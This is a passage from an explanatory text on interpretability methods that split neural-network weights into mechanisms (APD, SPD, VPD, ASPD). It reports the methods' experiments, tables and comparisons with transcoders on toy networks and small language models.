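Sharkey had suggested a network like this in reply to Filan's complaint, because its middle step isn't specific to any feature. A wider transcoder could keep splitting that step into narrower features, but subcomponents have to add up to the actual matrix, so extra ones should bring no benefit.

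SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for W and two for the identity matrix, and shrank the rest almost to nothing. In the larger version, it used 40 and 10, as expected. APD failed on this network. The identity matrix's two subcomponents have no individual meaning, since many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. But both are needed on almost every input, and they clearly belong together.

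This experiment is a better argument for splitting weights than the original toy network. "Pass the vector on" is one operation that applies to five different features, and an SAE trained on this layer would list the features without showing that the network treats them all alike. But the operation is trivial, and because it is nearly always active, the experiment doesn't show whether SPD could separate several operations that apply to the same operands at different times, such as the ten rotations for adding different digits.

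SPD also decomposed the network with 50 neurons differently from APD. Both methods split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece for each of the 100 functions. APD split the matrix after the neurons in the same way, but SPD found a single component of rank 50 there, which is active whichever input is present. In SPD's decomposition, the first matrix contains a separate step for each function, and the second carries all of the neurons' results back to the stream together.

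Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. SPD also splits the second matrix into roughly one piece per function if its penalty on importance is too strong. Unlike APD, SPD then reproduces the network's output much less accurately, which a researcher can see without knowing the true mechanisms.

When the neurons are spread over two or three layers, SPD's pieces for each function also span all of those layers. APD had struggled with more than two layers. SPD's results for these deeper networks still varied with the random starting values.

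### Rank as a measure of simplicity

Both methods equate simplicity with low rank, and Sharkey told Filan that the developers were "not fully happy" with this measure. The measure treats the identity matrix and an arbitrary scramble of the same number of dimensions as equally simple, although a person would find the identity matrix much easier to understand. The same operation can also have a higher total rank if the network spreads it over several layers, so APD may split it up. SPD has a similar bias because it counts the subcomponents in each layer separately.

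Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that depends only on the algorithm, but they have only a tentative suggestion for one. Without such a measure, a low-rank component, like a transform in a MOLT, is just a candidate for something a person can understand.

### Whether there is a true set of mechanisms

In a toy network, researchers can compare the pieces with the mechanisms they expect to find. This comparison is fairly convincing for the five-feature network, where anyone can check by hand that a single column is enough. It is less convincing for the 50-neuron network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they had been unsure of the correct split of its second matrix, and the re-examination suggests that the network doesn't do the task the way its designers assumed.

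Sharkey was undecided about whether a trained network has a true set of mechanisms at all. If a description of a hand-built network used more pieces than its designer had in mind, or more complicated ones, Sharkey would call it worse but not necessarily false. On this view, faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are standards for a good explanation. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to have found the network's own parts, which was the main advantage over SAEs and transcoders. The pieces still add up to the real weights, and anyone can still test what happens when they are removed.

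Both methods also assume that mechanisms add together in weight space, and that unused ones can be removed in any combination. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity. It holds approximately in their toy networks and in mathematical constructions that pack many circuits into one network, but they consider it an open empirical question whether it holds in other networks.

Some networks may have no separable mechanisms. Filan asked whether APD would work on networks trained to multiply elements of a mathematical group. Sharkey thought that in such a network, or in one trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), every mechanism might be active on every input. APD would then return the whole network as one component, which Sharkey called "a bullet I'm willing to bite". That result would be correct by APD's own standards, but it would not explain how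 the network adds. Sharkey added that these networks are unusual and are trained quite differently from language models.

How finely a network separates also depends on the inputs. Filan compared this to a car whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use on every journey. A method given only data from journeys would have no basis for separating them, but it could do so if the data also included a mechanic testing the speedometer on its own. Sharkey agreed, and said that a good method should give the same pieces when run on a large enough subset of the training data. Sharkey therefore wants researchers to use as wide a range of inputs as possible and to interpret the pieces only afterwards.

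## Splitting the weights of a language model

Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey developed APD and SPD on toy networks, where they had some idea of what the components should be. In 2026, they and five colleagues applied a successor method to a language model trained on ordinary text. They did most of the work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which likens a model's activations to its thoughts and its parameters to its code. By this analogy, reading the activations does not explain the computations that produced them.

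*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses adversarial Parameter Decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. The team trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split 24 of its matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer, and the two matrices of each MLP layer. They left out the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and back, which holds more than half of the parameters. As in SPD, each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another, and a separate network estimates its causal importance at every token.

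### Why unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination

A simple check of a decomposition is to switch off every unimportant component at once and see whether the output stays the same. The team describe a decomposition that would pass this check and explain nothing. Each text in the training data has its own component, which makes the network produce the right output on that text and is labeled important only there. One more component equals the network's real weights minus all the others, and is labeled unimportant everywhere. The components add up to the network's weights, and only one is needed for each text. But they are a lookup table of the training data, which someone could write without looking inside the network.

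This is a larger version of the false account in the previous section, in which five copying components and a filler added up to the right matrix. Both fail because leaving on some of the supposedly unimportant components changes the output.

VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same no matter which unimportant pieces are removed, fully or partly. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important under this requirement, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

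The stricter rule lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and another set for the output on a second, a network with both sets should still give the right output on both texts. In a lookup table, the pieces for one text would ruin the output on the other. A researcher could start with single texts and build up to a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets.

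### Searching for the worst combination

Thousands of pieces have too many combinations to test them all, so SPD tries random ones. Random tests can badly underestimate the damage an unlucky combination would do. Suppose 1,000 unimportant pieces each shift some output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Setting each to a random strength between 0 and 1 typically changes the total by about 0.09, but keeping all the upward ones and removing all the downward ones changes it by 5.

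VPD adds an adversary that repeatedly calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each unimportant piece's strength, then adjusts all the strengths to increase the error. Meanwhile, training adjusts the decomposition to reduce the same error. The error is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the partly ablated model, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

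The example with 1,000 pieces also shows why a perfect adversary would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, unused mechanisms still add a little interference, which normally averages out. An adversary that could pick out all the interference in one direction would reject a decomposition most people would consider correct. The team wanted the adversary to find systematic faults instead. In training, its chosen strengths carry over from one batch of texts to the next, so it can barely tailor them to a particular text. In evaluation, it starts afresh but must use the same strengths for every text in a batch.

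The other main addition concerns pieces that do two jobs. If two unrelated mechanisms write the same direction, u, but read different ones, v₁ and v₂, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which is also a single rank-one piece. SPD has no reason to separate them, because one piece is important whenever either mechanism is in use. VPD therefore adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for each piece, where s is roughly the number of tokens in the batch on which the piece is important. A piece that is important on six tokens incurs 6 × 2.8 = 16.8. Two pieces that are important on three tokens each incur 2 × (3 × 2) = 12, so training favours the split. The team added this penalty partly because pieces in some of their decompositions had seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The penalty does not always succeed.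 In the published decomposition, one piece is active on female names and words about women, but also in a range of other contexts.

The full loss, leaving out constant factors for the batch size, is

L = ½D_adv + ½D_rand + β₁ Σ gᵖ + β₂ Σ s log₂(1 + s) + β₃ Σ ‖W − Σ uvᵀ‖²

D_adv and D_rand are the divergences under adversarial and random ablation, g is causal importance, and the βs set the balance between the terms. The last term keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original matrices. VPD treats any remaining difference as one more unimportant piece, which the adversary can also remove.

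### What the pieces reproduce

Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were important at each token. The subcomponents in use were spread unevenly across layers, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

The table shows the prediction loss on new text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. In every row except the first, the team left out the small remainder that the subcomponents do not cover.

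| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

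Small differences between these losses represent a lot of compute, because a model improves slowly late in training. The second row is weak evidence about the decomposition, because the pieces are designed to add up to almost the original weights. The fourth row is more relevant to a reader of the decomposition, because it tests a model made only of the important pieces. That model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The corresponding figure for an SAE with 16 million features in one layer of GPT-4 was 10%, although the two models may not be comparable on this measure.

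Random strengths gave a better result than switching the unimportant pieces off because VPD trains on random strengths, but never specifically on having everything unimportant off. The team could have made the score with those pieces off almost perfect by training on that case, but they say this would be a form of cheating, as it would also reward a lookup table.

Adversarial ablation gave much worse results, which depended on how long the adversary searched.

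| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the ablated model gave that token a probability of 44%. At a divergence of 40.2, the probability would be practically zero. The adversary had to use the same strengths for all 128 passages in the batch, so a single unusual passage cannot explain the larger divergence. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces evidently matter.

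The team think a much more robust decomposition is possible, but they don't know how robust it needs to be. They suggest making it robust enough for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. That standard is sensible for editing a model but less satisfactory for deciding whether the pieces are the network's real mechanisms, since the argument against lookup tables relied on removing pieces in *any* combination.

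Another drawback is that the method needs a second network to estimate causal importance, an eight-layer transformer several times as large as the model under study. Without it, someone who has the list of subcomponents can run all of them but can't tell which 205 matter at a given token.

### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD harmed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether the team counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active parameters.

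However, VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The table shows how much the prediction loss then rose when they tested per-layer transcoders the same way they had trained them, and when they tested them a different way.

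| Method | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original model's activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations containing earlier transcoders' errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |

VPD's loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but most of them had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD's consistency is an advantage, though it comes partly from training on many different ablations.

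To test interpretability, the team showed a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to find the intruder. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, and better than features of transcoders trained on the final output. The team had discarded activity with an importance below 0.1, and including it lowered VPD's score considerably.

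VPD did best on feature splitting. The team ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use, by a slightly different method of counting. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs. The steady total is better evidence than the comparison of matches, which favours VPD partly because its subcomponents often have no close match at all in another run.

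That became clear when the team repeated each method with different random seeds, matched each unit with the most similar one from another run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
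| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Ordinary per-layer transcoders | 0.81 |
| Ordinary cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 |

Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01 as wholes, so the agreement is far above chance, but ordinary transcoders were much more consistent. The team suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This is possible, and a mechanism of higher rank can be divided in many ways. But the result makes it harder to treat any single subcomponent as a fixed part of the network, the way an analyst can treat an instruction as a fixed part of a program.

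### Attention to the previous token

The clearest operation that the team found takes place in the second attention layer, where several heads look mainly at the token before the current one. Once VPD has split the query and key matrices, each head's attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · y)

The vector x enters the layer at the current position, and y enters it at the earlier position. The query subcomponent reads v_q and writes u_q, and the key subcomponent reads v_k and writes u_k. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model represents word order. The first and last factors measure how strongly each subcomponent is active. The middle factor determines the effect of their combination at each distance.

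Suppose the query subcomponent has a strength of 3 and the key subcomponent has a strength of 2. Their write directions have length 1. These directions are the same when the key is one token back, and the angle between them grows by 40 degrees with each additional token of distance.

| Tokens back | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 0.77 = 4.6 |
| 1 | 6 × 1 = 6.0 |
| 2 | 6 × 0.77 = 4.6 |
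| 3 | 6 × 0.17 = 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 × −0.5 = −3.0 |

With no other pairs and only these five positions, the softmax gives the previous token two-thirds of the attention. A real head adds up many rotations at different speeds, so it can favor certain distances more sharply.

In the trained model, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, so their strengths carry almost no information about the text. Their combined contribution to attention is large for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. When the team removed subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this pattern. On individual prompts, subtracting only the pair's contribution also destroyed the pattern.

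The operation is spread across several heads. Each write direction contains a section for each of the layer's six heads, so a single pair can affect them all. The pair is strongest in the head that attends most to the previous token (about 60% of its attention on average), but it also has substantial weights in others. These heads seem to read mostly different information from the earlier position, although the evidence is weak. A researcher who studied the heads one at a time would have found several "previous token heads" and might have missed that they share one mechanism.

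Neither subcomponent performs the operation by itself. Query subcomponent 316 also combines with key subcomponent 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. This pair has most effect at greater distances, and it makes many heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Subcomponent 316 therefore takes part in two different operations, depending on which key subcomponent it combines with.

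A third example shows that a subcomponent can be active without being important. Query subcomponent 308 is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". Key subcomponent 218 responds to "it", and key subcomponent 485 mainly to "there". Without one of these keys to match, subcomponent 308 has little effect on attention, so the model doesn't need it. The match is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

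VPD could isolate the previous-token operation because few other mechanisms in these matrices are always in use. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team member acknowledged that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in a layer if every token used all of them, as with the steering wheel and speedometer in Filan's example.

### Labels from the text

The team found these operations by examining weights and running ablations, but did so for only a small number of subcomponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, labeled each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents in about eight words. Gemini based each label on up to 30 passages where the subcomponent was important, and on statistics about the tokens in the text and the decomposed model's next predictions.

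The labels include "fires on punctuation and symbols" and "first token of the sequence". As with transcoder features, most describe when a subcomponent is active, not what it does. This is an especially serious problem for subcomponents like 316 and 329, which are active almost everywhere. Nobody could tell from any collection of passages that together they direct attention to the previous token, because that depends on how their write directions align.

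The automatic labels can also omit simple conditions. Two query subcomponents in the same layer tend to be active just after the first token of a text, but their labels did not include this. Other subcomponents had no clear pattern.

### Closing a bracket

To follow a computation through the whole model, the team kept the subcomponents fixed and relearned their importance for a single prediction. One prompt was "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547.

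When the team switched off everything unimportant, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">". In their account, information about "<" passes through the first MLP layer, and attention in the third layer carries it to "v", where subcomponents in the third and fourth MLP layers promote ">".

This describes part of what the model does. When the team removed one of the two main MLP subcomponents from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.158. It fell to 0.243 when they removed the other, and to 0.046 when they removed both. The model shifted towards other marks such as ")", which suggests that it retained the information that something needed closing but not what kind of bracket it was. However, the 14 subcomponents failed completely under adversarial ablation. When the team relearned the importance scores with the adversary running, 158 subcomponents remained.

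An invented example shows how an account can leave out so much and still give the right answer. Suppose one mechanism adds 5 to the score for ">", another adds 6 to the score for ")", and a third subtracts 4 from the score for ")". With all three on, ">" wins by 5 to 2. It also wins with only the first on, so the other two look unnecessary. But if the adversary restores the second without the third, ")" wins by 6 to 5, so the model's choice depends on all three.

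The second layer's attention shows the same problem in the real model. When the team removed that layer's attention output subcomponents at "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the account with 158 subcomponents. When they switched off everything unimportant, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that this attention layer did not matter. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 0.021, much as in the original model.

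The larger account also shows two attention layers working in sequence. The second layer passes information about the open bracket to "v", partly through the previous-token operation. That information helps activate a third-layer query for earlier opening marks. Removing the third layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

The team found the same difference for "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A supposed explanation with six subcomponents gave 0.895, doing better at the task than the model, but four steps of adversarial search reduced this to less than 0.0005. With 150 subcomponents, the probability after adversarial search was much higher, at 0.443. This is still below the model's 0.586, so the larger account probably leaves something out as well.

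The team argue that these results cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, because few use an adversary. The criticism would apply to many circuits in earlier sections, including those made of neurons, where the researchers fixed the other units at average values. Such circuits can still show which parts are enough to produce a behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about which parts the model uses, and a circuit that outperforms the model is a good reason for suspicion.

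### An attribution graph is not a program

The team drew these accounts as attribution graphs, with subcomponents as the nodes. The edge from a source to a target is

(change in target per unit of source) × (source's strength) × (source's importance)

They measured the first factor with gradients, blocking all routes through other subcomponents so that only the direct effect counted. This gives one number for each pair on one prompt.

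These numbers do not describe how the target depends on its sources. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), where a is 3 and b is 1. The attributions are 3 and −1, which add up to the neuron's output of 2. If b were 5, the neuron would output 0, but extending the graph's numbers to this case would give 3 − 5 = −2, because the graph does not record the ReLU. As in APD, gradients are also misleading when a softmax is close to saturation.

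*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* states that nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph without the original model. A computational graph, such as a disassembled program, would instead specify the function at each node, so that someone could run it on a new input.

The subcomponents do better than the graph in this respect because they are pieces of weights, so they run when put back into the original architecture. But they don't come with a readable account of how they combine. In attention, the formula for pairs provides much of this account, up to the softmax. In an MLP layer, however, thousands of neurons lie between the subcomponents of the first matrix and those of the second, and each neuron may respond to many subcomponents at once.

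To get a rough idea of how complicated these combinations are, the team measured how often two subcomponents of an MLP layer's first matrix push strongly on the same neurons at the same token. Many of the strongest overlaps were within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that overlap with almost all the others. If this holds up, researchers might be able to study the groups separately. But the measure does not show whether an overlap affects the output, and the team call the investigation very preliminary.

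### Changing one write direction

If a subcomponent is part of the mechanism, editing it should have a predictable effect. Looking for a simple case, the team found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with the direction that promotes the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", and treated other colons much as before.

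They compared this edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable matrix to an existing one. Fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the surprised face with fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticon and in text generally. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more elsewhere.

The team describe the task as cherry-picked because they chose one that involved few subcomponents. They also used the first editing technique they tried, so a better one may exist. The comparison also somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the team used the subcomponent's own activity to find the training examples. For now, the edit is useful mainly as a test of the decomposition. It shows that the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons well enough for someone to attach a new result to it by hand.

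Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a stricter test. They studied how a 12-layer model completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in ordinary code. Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for a different reason.

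Training only requires that people can remove unimportant subcomponents, not that they can rewire important ones, so this success is good evidence that the read and write directions mean what they appear to mean. Vigouroux and Sharkey did not try the exchange on any other pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. However, the task is easy because each line is a short memorised sequence.

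### Narrower targets and larger models

Decomposing the whole 12-layer model would have taken a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the parts that process a chosen set of target texts. They trained on the target texts and ordinary text at the same time. Each matrix has a catch-all piece that contains everything not yet split into subcomponents. On the target texts, the adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to perform the model's computation without it. The catch-all stays on for ordinary text.

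They also used this method to extract only the subcomponents that Goodfire's four-layer model uses for CSS, the language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but much less so on other languages (at least 2). Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

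The subcomponents depend on the chosen texts. For the numpy and pandas lines, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. One reason is that two mechanisms can merge into one subcomponent if they are always active together on the target texts. Runs with different random seeds agreed closely, but they had far fewer subcomponents to match than a full decomposition has.

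Vigouroux and Sharkey also identified a weakness that applies to VPD. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone, training may mark only one as important, because removing the other changes nothing. They built a small network with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and their method missed many of the duplicate pieces. They found early signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. Someone who used such a decomposition to erase dangerous knowledge might remove one copy and leave another.

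When they published these results in July 2026, the four-layer model was still the largest anyone had fully decomposed. The Goodfire team had announced that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the first outside test on larger models was discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai at the University of Florida applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with a version of a transcoder and their own method, ASPD. The table shows the share of intruder passages that a language model identified, where guessing would give 0.20.

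| Model | VPD | Transcoder | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Ignoring low importance scores had helped considerably in Goodfire's own test, but it left VPD near chance on the two larger models. The researchers also chose features of an independent SAE and removed the pieces that most affected those features. With VPD, this was no more selective than removing pieces at random.

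These results come from people proposing a rival method, and VPD is sensitive to several settings that researchers have to tune for each model. Splitting one matrix is also different from splitting them all. But their explanation is plausible. VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, and in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers to reach the matrix being split. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD's scores, though only to 0.25 and 0.24 on the larger models.

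ASPD avoids the problem by using activations again. It trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and ties each piece of the matrix to one of its features, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is. The active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output. This makes the pieces much easier to label. However, ASPD doesn't require that the pieces add up to the original weights, or that unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. Its pieces may therefore be open to the objections that led the Goodfire team to add an adversary.

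Even so, the Florida group found attention operations of a similar form. They applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and examined sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found a head that attends to the repeated name, which helps prevent later heads from copying it. ASPD identified one query piece and one key piece that contribute strongly to this attention pattern, and removing the pair from the weights largely suppressed the pattern.
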